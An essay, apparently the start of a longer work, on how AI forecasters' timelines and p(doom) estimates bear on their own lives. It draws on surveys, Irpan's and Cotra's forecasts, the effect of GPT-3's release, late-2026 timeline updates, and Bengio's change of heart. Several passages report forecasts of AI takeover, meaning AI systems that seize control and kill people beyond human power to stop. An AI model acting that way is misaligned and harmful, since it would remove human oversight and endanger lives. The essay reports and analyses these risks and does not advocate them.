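# How expecting transformative AI within their lifetimes affects the people who forecast it

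## What AI forecasters expect, and why the date matters to them personally

Many of the people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to change the world drastically within their lifetimes, and some of them think it may well kill them. They publish forecasts with probabilities and years, and revise them when something surprises them, as many did after the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Such a forecast also implies how old the forecaster will be when their profession disappears, and whether their savings will ever be of use to them.

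The broadest term for what AI forecasters expect is *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, predicted an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution" within a decade. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability rather than effect. It means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual or economically valuable work, but people disagree about how capable it must be. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), requires AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, sets a higher standard in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), requiring AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive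 tasks.

The wording of a question affects AI forecasts more than one might guess. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047. A separate group, asked the same about every *occupation*, gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap.

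### How to read a timeline

A *timeline* is the set of probabilities a person assigns to possible arrival dates. People often give only the *median*, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance of arrival. Here is Alexander's timeline for AGI, using his 90% definition, next to the age of someone who is 30 in late 2026.

| By | Chance that AGI has arrived | Age of a person who is 30 now |
|---|---|---|
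| 2027 | 25% | 31 |
| 2034 | 50% | 38 |
| 2045 | 75% | 49 |

The figures are cumulative, so the 50% for 2034 includes the 25% for 2027. The seven years from 2028 to 2034 account for another 25 points, about 3.6 a year, and the eleven years after that account for 25 more, about 2.3 a year. The remaining 25% is for later dates or never. This counts as a *short timeline*, one with much of its probability in the next few years or the next decade or two.

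A forecaster's median can differ from the year they think most likely. Alexander's median is 2034, but in the scenario he finds most probable, AGI arrives in 2031. His median is later because he also gives some probability to much later dates. Readers misunderstood *AI 2027* on this point. Its title gives the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians were somewhat later, and they eventually added a note to the website to explain this.

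People state the danger separately from the timeline, as a *p(doom)*, their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Alexander's is about 20%, though he says the number is rough. He puts the chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause in AI development at 40%, which by a naive calculation should lower his p(doom) to perhaps 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and he admits he may just have grown attached to the figure.

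### From a date to a personal risk

Suppose that the 30-year-old expects to live another 50 years, to 2076. On Alexander's timeline there is a 75% chance that AGI arrives by the time they are 49. The table stops there, so the remaining three decades need a guess. If 10 of the 25 leftover points fall before 2076, the chance of living to see AGI is 85%. (AGI stands in for transformative AI here, which is a small cheat: Alexander gives only even odds that AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of becoming able to do it.) Multiplying by p(doom) gives

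0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17,

a 17% chance of dying because of AI.

That estimate of personal risk is too high, because Alexander's 20% applies to what he calls the point of no return, after which people could no longer stop an AI that tried to eliminate them. He gives a 50% chance that this point comes within ten years of AGI, and 75% that it comes within fifty. Linear interpolation between his figures gives a roughly 60% chance that it comes before 2076, which lowers the personal risk to about 12%. Some people quote a p(doom) that already allows for AGI never arriving, and multiplying that figure by the probability that AGI arrives counts the possibility twice.

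For comparison, American life tables give a 30-year-old a chance of roughly one or two in a thousand of dying within the year, from all causes. A risk of 12% to 17%, spread evenly over fifty years, is between 2 and 3.5 in a thousand per year. So a 30-year-old who accepts Alexander's numbers thinks this risk is at least as large as the risk from all other causes of death at that age. The lifetime total is less unusual, since heart disease causes about a fifth of American deaths, but most of those deaths come in old age, while half of Alexander's probability for AGI falls before this person turns 39.

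This arithmetic is no better than its inputs, which are one thoughtful blogger's guesses, but it shows what the belief implies if taken literally.

### Who the forecasters are

Few of the people who hold such timelines forecast for a living. Machine learning researchers are the largest group, and surveys are the best record of their views. The research group AI Impacts polled them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Grace and colleagues warn that these respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack any general skill at forecasting.

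A much smaller group works at AI safety organisations, which study how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it. METR, for instance, measures what AI systems can do, and the AI Futures Project publishes updated timelines every few months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, is one of the oldest of these organisations. It spent most of its history on the theory of how to make superhuman AI safe. Its leaders are among the most pessimistic people in the field, and it now argues for an international halt to developing superhuman AI.

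Much of the conversation happens in two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out, using evidence and calculation, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Rationalists share an interest in reasoning well under uncertainty. Their main public meeting places are the EA Forum and LessWrong, respectively, where people post their timelines, their p(doom) and sometimes their feelings about them. These posts are a rich source of testimony, though from a small and self-selected population.

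Journalists often call people who worry about AI "doomers", a label many of them would not choose. These people include prominent researchers as well as people who write on internet forums. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio.

### Where expectations stand in late 2026

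Timelines shortened abruptly in November 2026. METR had just estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, the AI Futures Project published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

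Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead had both expected much slower progress earlier in the year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Halstead put the chance of reaching that milestone by January 2030 at only 60%. Three months later, both men expected the harder milestone within about a year.

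Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also described himself as coming round to the idea that enormous changes might be "months rather than years" away. Paul Christiano was blunter when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series of three public talks that Hinton hosts in Toronto. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, later led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported that he opened the lectures on 9 November by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do today, and that nobody could stop them. He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but he hopes the real figure is lower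 because governments may step in.

A week later, Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%. He also said that if nobody slows down, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that within a year there will be superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Christiano said that many people would be reasonably likely to die in a takeover, not that everyone would. If half of people died, to take an illustrative figure, a 10% risk of takeover would mean a 5% risk of death within about a year, which is 25 to 50 times the ordinary figure for a 30-year-old. Christiano drew a similar conclusion, telling the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. At the 50% figure, his claim would hold if a takeover killed more than about two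 in five people, because AI would then be a more likely cause of death than heart disease.

Many informed people think this goes too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings, then grew uneasy with the conclusions people drew from them. He points out that METR measured the speed of AI research, and that people with long timelines never denied this research might speed up. They doubt the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because that step may require data that is slow to collect.

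Tadepalli also doubts that AI is helping Anthropic's researchers as much as they report. Staff polls suggested a speed-up of as much as twelvefold. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer firing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models, and he suspects the researchers would disagree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. This seems to me the most serious objection, though it concerns 2027 and doesn't rule out the 2030s. He adds that people's revisions to their forecasts look "suspiciously asymmetric", which raises the separate question of whether emotion is influencing them.

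Some people don't expect transformative AI for a long time. A commenter on the EA Forum post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, and appealed to the opinion of most AI experts. That appeal is weak, because the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10% chance by 2027, even on a demanding definition.

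The recent record also counts against very slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events and found that AI researchers, the public and "superforecasters" (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) had mostly expected too little. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now, and underestimating progress in mathematics does not show that their forecasts for the end of work or the end of the world are also too slow.

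### Soon, badly, and beyond one's control

People with "short timelines" expect transformative AI to arrive soon, but they don't necessarily expect to die from it. Beliefs about when it will arrive, whether it will go badly, and whether one can do anything about it are separate, and people hold them in most of the possible combinations.

The heads of the leading AI companies expect AGI soon and mostly talk about it with enthusiasm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written of a "glorious future". By contrast, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the interviewer for *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Tsvi, who cares about reducing existential risk, argues in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that AGI within ten years is *not* extremely likely. He makes this argument because he thinks his colleagues neglect plans that would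 pay off later. Alexander's forecast falls somewhere in between, with a 20% p(doom) and a 40% chance that life in 2100 looks like utopia to the people living it.

These beliefs probably affect people differently. Expecting transformative AI soon unsettles people's plans, because long training or a pension looks like a worse bet even if the future is wonderful. People who expect disaster see a threat to their own lives and everyone else's, even if they think it is forty years away. Believing that nothing will help is perhaps what separates despair from fear, and people can expect AI soon, or expect disaster, without believing that. Christiano, whose numbers are the most alarming of anyone's here, still wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him saying that "they should stop that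 right now". Alexander thinks that a strong, well-resourced safety team, rather than a mediocre one, would lower p(doom) by 20 percentage points.

But those are things companies and governments could do. Someone who doesn't work at an AI company can believe humanity has a choice and still feel they personally have none. Another commenter under the same EA Forum post suggested donating to or joining the campaign for a pause, and said that in their experience being active about the threat helps. This is one person's account of how they felt, which may have little to do with whether the campaign changes anything.

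## How the release of GPT-3 in 2020 moved the dates

In May 2020 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 was by far the largest neural network anyone had announced, but OpenAI had changed little apart from the size. Both models learned by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word in a large amount of text, much of it from the web.

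GPT-3 surprised people with how many different things it could do without further training. Until then, researchers who wanted a model to translate or answer questions usually trained it on many examples of that one task. With GPT-3, they could often type two English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a third English sentence, and the model would continue in French. OpenAI reported that this "few-shot" method sometimes performed nearly as well as the best systems built for a single task. In July, once outsiders had access, a programmer made a tool that turned a plain description of a web page's layout into code. Other early users had GPT-3 write parodies of Harry Potter in a range of styles.

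### Why size mattered to the dates

A forecast of AGI depends heavily on what the forecaster thinks is missing. If the missing piece is an idea nobody has had yet, there is very little to extrapolate from. Forecasters who think models mostly need to be larger can look at chip prices and company budgets, which follow fairly steady trends, and try to estimate how large is enough.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argues that neural networks given more data and computation generalise better and acquire new abilities, without any fundamental redesign. Many people had expected the returns to size to shrink or even turn negative by GPT-3's scale, and Gwern admits to being surprised that they didn't. GPT-3's hundredfold increase in size over GPT-2 was a fairly severe test, and passing it made another hundredfold increase look worth trying.

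In 2015, the machine learning researcher Alex Irpan guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from computation and half from better algorithms. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, August 2020) revised the split to about 65% computation and 35% algorithms. Giving computation a larger share shortens the timeline because worldwide demand drives hardware improvements, while new ideas depend on the number of researchers in one field. Irpan had also expected a shortage of labelled data to slow progress, since ten times as many labels need roughly ten times as much human work, but GPT-3 had learned from web text that nobody had checked sentence by sentence.

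The most urgent version of the argument came in July 2020 from Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, Jones (2020) used *overhang* to mean a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but haven't realised it. Once somebody realises, AI improves much faster than anyone expected. His evidence was mostly a comparison of budgets. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computation and another $10 million in labour, so a model a hundred times larger might cost a billion dollars. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and as much again on capital investment, or $120 billion in total (Jones rounded it to $100 billion). The larger model would therefore take about 1% of their combined annual spending. Jones thought the only obstacle was that executives still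 saw language models as a research curiosity, and he expected the larger projects to start within months.

### What changed was the stage of life

Irpan's record is unusually useful because he gave dates three times for the same definition of AGI, a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work. The table includes his January 2024 revision (Irpan, 2024) and shows how old someone who was 30 in 2020 would be in each year.

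| Chance that AGI has arrived | Forecast made in 2015 | Forecast made in 2020 | Forecast made in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 (age 55) | 2035 (age 45) | 2028 (age 38) |
| 50% | 2050 (age 60) | 2045 (age 55) | 2045 (age 55) |
| 90% | 2070 (age 80) | 2070 (age 80) | 2070 (age 80) |

The 2015 forecast already gave this person a 90% chance of seeing AGI by the age of 80, and the 2020 revision did not change that figure. The chance of seeing it before retiring at 65 rose only slightly, from 60% to 66% by linear interpolation. The chance of seeing it before the age of 50 rose more, from under 10% to about 30%. In the years before 50, people pay off a mortgage, raise children and expect to recoup the cost of a long training, and one forecaster later postponed a second child.

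Some people moved their dates much further. In the summer of 2020, a commenter on LessWrong reported going from a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Assuming a constant chance each year, that is a rise from about 1.7% a year to 6.7%. For a 30-year-old, the median moves from age 70, in retirement, to age 40, in mid-career.

A jump of that size was rare, even on LessWrong. In August and September 2020, about a dozen of its users posted full probability distributions for when human-level AI would arrive. The combined distribution, weighted by readers' votes, had a median of June 2047, within a few years of Irpan's. One participant thought many people had overreacted to GPT-3. Another, who gave much earlier dates than most, said of themselves that they would turn out to be either foolish or doomed.

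The scaling hypothesis explains why Irpan changed his early dates but kept his late ones. If larger models keep improving, AGI could come quite soon, because companies can raise their spending quickly. If the improvement stops, researchers must again wait for unknown ideas, and GPT-3 provided no evidence about how long those take. Evidence for scaling therefore makes early dates more likely and leaves the distant dates roughly where they were. In 2024, Irpan gave this as his main reason for bringing his 10% date forward to 2028 while leaving his median at 2045.

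In 2020 Irpan worried that he might be paying too much attention to recent successes, but at least one reader thought he was too cautious. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the reader found a 10% chance by 2035 surprisingly low for someone who credited computation with 65% of progress. The reader argued that by then a dollar would buy 20 to 100 times as much computation, and that training budgets could easily grow a thousandfold. Irpan had no calculation to offer in response. He had written that the size of his shift came from a gut feeling and that readers should choose their own.

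### The most careful forecast of 2020

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, based her forecast on a calculation. She spent more than a year on the report, which people in the field call *Bio Anchors*. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog, describes it as the landmark forecast of the early 2020s.

The report first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and weighted them by plausibility. The most natural one starts from the computing power of a human brain, and the most extreme adds up all the computation animal brains have done during evolution. She then estimates how fast the computation available for training is growing by multiplying what companies would spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how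 efficiently algorithms use it. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the available computation reaches the amount required.

Cotra estimated a chance of about 15% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She was open about the uncertainty. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a review of forecasts that drew on her report, lists a median of 2040 under her most aggressive assumptions and 2090 under her most conservative ones.

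Two years later she revised her own view to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and a median of about 2040. Raising the probability for 2036 from 15% to 35% roughly tripled the odds, from 0.18 to 0.54, so what she had learned since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. For the person who was 30 in 2020, the median moved from age 60 to 50.

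Her most important reason was a change in what she thought transformative AI required, which had little to do with any particular model. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker or scientist does. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because that would speed up progress so much that the rest would soon follow. She also expected training to take less computation, because she had assumed that a model would need practice at learning long, difficult skills from scratch, and shorter tasks now seemed sufficient for AI research. She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by nearly a factor of ten. She gave less weight to actual events. Larger models had kept improving when they might have stalled, and they had beaten forecasters' predictions on some benchmarks.

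Readers found it strange that the new numbers added 3.75 percentage points a year to the probability of transformative AI between 2036 and 2040, but only one point a year in the 2040s. Cotra replied that this might be reasonable, because spending on training could grow very fast while it was still small, but by the 2040s companies would be spending tens of billions and could not keep increasing that spending as quickly. Several readers still thought the drop was too sharp, since nobody could know that the slowdown would come around 2040.

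### How much of the change GPT-3 caused

Nearly all the evidence about individuals is what they wrote about themselves, and it supports the story that GPT-3's release caused panic less strongly than one might expect. Irpan wrote his post mainly because people had begun trying GPT-3, but he had already changed his dates by then. He listed several other reasons for the change. Five years of research had surprised him more often than he thought it should have, so he widened his range. He had neglected how better software tools speed up research. Several recent methods for learning from unlabeled images had impressed him. He wrote that GPT-3 by itself was no reason "to radically adjust what I believe to be possible".

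GPT-3 may still have contributed to Irpan's change of mind. OpenAI's paper came out in May and people began using the model in earnest in July, so he could have read about the results beforehand. In 2024 he gave a simpler account, saying he had changed his mind mostly because the scaling hypothesis had proved to have some weight behind it. Both accounts may be honest, but by 2024 he had watched scaling succeed, which could easily have made his other reasons less prominent in his memory.

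Cotra's report is even weaker evidence that GPT-3 changed forecasts. She did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020, so GPT-3 came out near the end. Without an earlier estimate of hers for comparison, there is no way to tell whether it changed her forecast.

Many people who read the GPT-3 paper thought it was dull. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger and an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2" and the paper a disappointment. GPT-3 did only moderately well on a standard test of language understanding, and its few-shot scores seemed unimpressive. Gwern (2022) writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that this was the consensus at first, and that researchers scoffed at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains. Opinion changed over the following months as people saw samples of its writing.

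There is also a good argument that GPT-3 shouldn't have changed a well-informed person's forecast much. One LessWrong user was alarmed that the end times might be near, then decided the alarm was mostly unwarranted because GPT-3 was about what GPT-2 should have led them to expect. If their timeline needed shortening, they should have shortened it a year earlier. The logic seems right, since only a surprise is a reason to revise a forecast. But most people had not worked out in 2019 what a model a hundred times larger would do, so GPT-3 did surprise them.

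Others had the same evidence but didn't react until much later. *Updating my AI timelines* (2022) is by a forecaster who had offered earlier that year to bet against people with short timelines. The forecaster had tried GPT-3 and found its dialogue incoherent and its replies superficial. In late November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a version trained to hold a conversation. The forecaster wrote that its release revealed "that GPT-3 was stronger than I had thought". They didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities, so they described the change in their view as correcting their own ignorance. Their median date for the first year in which the world economy grows by more than 30% moved to about 2047. Yoshua Bengio also changed his mind after ChatGPT rather than after GPT-3.

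These are all people who chose to write about their timelines, and somebody whose dates stayed the same in 2020 had little reason to publish a post about it. Nine months after his warning, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and said he had wrongly assumed his own reaction was typical. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to work on AI safety, even in circles where he would have expected it.

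Aggregate forecasts partly get around this problem. The website Metaculus lets anyone enter predictions and combines them into a single forecast. One of its questions asks when a single system will meet a modest standard for AGI, which includes solving the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture of the questions and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the forecast as 2050 in early 2020. By August 2020 it had dropped to 2032, its earliest date until then, and the timing fits GPT-3 very well. But by October 2021 the forecast had climbed back to 2047, undoing 15 of the 18 years. It fell again in the spring of 2022 after a run of impressive papers, and by the time GPT-4 had come out in 2023 it stood at January 2026.

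If GPT-3 caused the first drop, its effect on this crowd mostly wore off within about a year. The date may instead have moved because new forecasters joined, without existing ones changing their minds. The Decoder reports that the number of forecasters grew from about 20 to 747, and with so few at the start, a handful of excited newcomers could have moved the date by years. The same thing may have happened in spring 2022, when the number of forecasters rose by a quarter in one month.

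The AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed are a broader group, and few of them seem to have changed their dates after GPT-3. On the question about every task, their 50% date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022, two years after GPT-3. The large general shift, to 2047, came only in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Surveys so far apart would miss a temporary dip in 2020 like the one on Metaculus, but a change of one year over six years suggests that GPT-3 did not transform the field's expectations. It seems to have greatly changed the dates of a small number of people, mostly those who already took AGI seriously, and to have prompted others to write down a change that was already under way.

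### The forecasts of 2020, six years later

Most forecasts made in 2020 now seem to have put AGI too late, judging by the progress since then and by what informed people now expect. They can't yet be checked against the arrival of AGI, which by most definitions hasn't happened.

Cotra's mistake is the easiest to locate because she showed her calculations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was about right on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. But she badly underestimated progress in the efficiency of algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% or so she expected. She had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition, a fairly easy task where researchers had already found most of the improvements, and she had said that this was the part she had researched least. The *effective* computation behind the largest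 models, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she expected. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of about 140,000 instead of 600.

Growth of 10.7-fold a year reaches a given level about 1.85 times as fast as growth of 3.6-fold. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of her model, which allowed for AI speeding up its own development and had a median of 2043, or 23 years after 2020. As a rough estimate, dividing those 23 years by 1.85 gives a little over 12, which moves the median to about 2032. A proper recalculation with the corrected inputs gives 2030. The original model had put the chance of a date that early below 10%.

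The same figures suggest that better algorithms contributed nearly as much as the scaling that made GPT-3 so striking. Computation grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, so on a logarithmic scale algorithms account for about 46% of the combined growth. Irpan raised his estimate of computation's share from 50% in 2015 to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024, and by this measure his first estimate was the closest. The comparison is loose, because extra hardware also lets researchers test more algorithms. But the advocates of scaling were right that AI could come this far without a wholly new approach, and that mattered more for the dates.

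In 2020 Irpan described how AGI might come soon, to see whether he could dismiss the scenario. In it, somebody builds a popular tool on a model like GPT-3, revenue from customers pays for more hardware, and researchers crowd into the few methods that benefit from scale. He judged that too many things had to go right for this to happen. In 2024 he wrote that everything he had thought unlikely had come true.

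Jones was wrong about the speed. Nine months after his post, nobody had announced a project with close to a hundred times GPT-3's computation, and he conceded that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought. The enormous spending he had in mind came some years later. In 2022, Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. Gwern has since called this the most important of the predictions that failed, because ChatGPT's popularity panicked those companies into doing the opposite. The same list of predictions included mathematics as a field where AI might advance suddenly, which now looks prescient.

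Of the forecasts made in 2020, the LessWrong commenter's 50% by 2030 is probably nearest to current opinion among people who follow the subject closely. It matches the corrected version of Cotra's model and is four years earlier than the median in *My AI Opinions*. Current opinion is an unreliable standard, though. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) describes how many experts' timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened again within months. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, for example, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and two months later called them "alien tools" that were rocking his profession.

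## Why a forecast can be held for years before it is felt

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, writes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that he laughed when he first heard about the danger from AI, at a picnic in 2013. He later found the argument strong enough to take seriously and went to work at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, but he still felt very little. One night he asked someone in the institute's kitchen how he should imagine AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives". Nuclear war made him picture charred cities, while AI made him picture nanobots, which he was bad at imagining.

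Some of the people he met in the field were badly frightened or depressed, but many weren't, and they didn't seem to be protecting themselves on purpose. They accepted the argument but still expected ordinary life to continue. They lacked a *felt belief*, one that affects a person's emotions and everyday behaviour.

### Belief and alief

Tamar Gendler, a philosopher at Yale, coined the word *alief* for an automatic response that can contradict what a person believes. In *Alief and Belief* (2007) she defines it as a mental state that links an impression of something, a feeling about it and a readiness to act. Her leading example is the Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet out over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it. But they see the drop, feel afraid and tense up, ready to back away.

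These visitors aren't worrying about a small chance that the glass will break. Gendler imagines crossing a similar bridge to rescue her child, completely certain that it is safe, and thinks she would still shudder. Spelling out the truth doesn't help much either. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues, people watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened from the second bottle, although its label was true. Alief follows associations, which people build up through experience and can't drop at will.

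Forecasters have the opposite problem to the visitors on the Skywalk, because they believe in a danger but feel safe. Part of the explanation may be that they have always associated their everyday surroundings with safety. A median date also brings very little to mind. Gendler retells a story from David Hume about the Athenians, who rejected a secret plan to burn the ships of all the other Greeks and rule the sea. They had been told only that the plan was highly advantageous and deeply unjust, and Hume thought they would have been much more tempted if they had known the details. A forecast of "a 50% chance by 2034" gives about as little detail as the Athenians were given.

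Some philosophers think psychology doesn't need the concept of alief. Gendler also relied partly on an experiment in which reading words about old age made people walk more slowly, and other researchers later failed to reproduce it. But people do feel vertigo on the Skywalk, whether or not we call it alief.

A less flattering explanation is that forecasters only half believe their forecasts. Gendler discusses the philosopher H. H. Price's description of people who step into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but go straight under it when they are late for a train. They act on the superstition in some settings but not others, though their evidence is the same. A researcher who gives an early date for AGI in a survey, then chooses a pension without considering that forecast, may be doing something similar. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that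 sincere agreement isn't enough for full belief, and that one must also "walk the walk". By that standard, some published timelines are closer to opinions about what the evidence supports than to full beliefs.

### Yoshua Bengio, 2019 to 2026

*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which Yoshua Bengio published in August 2023, describes in unusual detail how his feelings changed. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication and understood its argument that people could lose control of an AI whose aims differ from theirs. But he had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening, and he expected society to benefit greatly from AI long before it became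 dangerous. He was glad that other people studied safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the deliberate reasoning they lacked.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he looked for its mistakes, found some, and concluded that it was still far from reasoning properly. Within a month or two he was more impressed, because it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computation and data. He had also spent more than two years on a method of his own that might supply what was missing. His estimate for human-level AI moved from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

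TIME reported in September 2023 that Bengio took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He compared this to believing you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". In his essay, Bengio wrote that his grandson, then 20 months old, was constantly in his thoughts. His new forecast ranged from when the boy would be almost 7 to when he would be almost 22. Bengio wrote that some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away.

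Bengio wrote the essay partly to correct a headline. On 31 May 2023 the BBC had published *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work*, and Bengio says he never told the BBC or anyone else that he felt lost. He says he told them the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their identity around doing something useful. The BBC article includes that remark, but it also quotes him as saying "You could say I feel lost", and that one has to keep going. Only a recording could settle who is right. In the essay he describes changing his mind about whether his work fitted his values, which is a more specific trouble than feeling lost.

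Bengio's forecast changed along with his feelings, so his case is not a clean example of believing a forecast without feeling it. In 2019 he accepted that superhuman AI might be dangerous but didn't expect it soon. Even then, "decades" could have fallen within his children's lifetimes, so the distant date can't fully explain why he felt so little. He puts much of it down to self-image, because people want to think their work is good and find comfort in arguments that let them. In a January 2026 interview with Goldman for *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (2026), he called this "motivated cognition" and said it had lasted until it "exploded in my face thinking about my children".

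His later accounts give his family a larger part in the change. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he didn't take the safety arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and his grandchild, who was there with him. He says "love, not fear" made him change course. The 2023 essay starts with ChatGPT and the shorter timeline, and the grandchild appears only later. He may have shortened the story for an audience or come to see it differently.

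Yoshua Bengio's outlook has improved since 2023, when he told TIME that the situation "looks desperate for humanity", though he still expects great danger. In January 2026, Goldman reported that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" within a year. He had founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions and have no goals of its own. The work had convinced him that AI without hidden aims is possible. Hampson's 2026 profile *Yoshua Bengio* quotes him saying "I'm a doer" to reject the label "doomer".

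In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio wrote in *AI Is at a Turning Point* that recent cybersecurity incidents were "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. A week later, in RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026), he named the destruction of humanity as one extreme possibility but was also optimistic about steering towards a more democratic outcome. On 24 November, CBS News ran a profile of him under the headline "We're racing towards huge dangers", quoting his own words.

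These statements are consistent if he thinks a solution exists and the leading companies aren't pursuing it. Between 2023 and 2026, he lost mainly the sense that nothing could be done. But he leads the organisation whose method gives him hope, so his own warning about motivated cognition applies to that hope too.

### What turns assent into feeling

Talking to a machine seems to affect people more than reading about one. Language models improved fast, as Carlsmith had expected, yet using the new ones still shook him. Another time, he spoke aloud to an AI and it answered in a very human-sounding voice. He realised he had never really imagined a conversation with an intelligent machine, although he had used Siri and spent years thinking about AGI.

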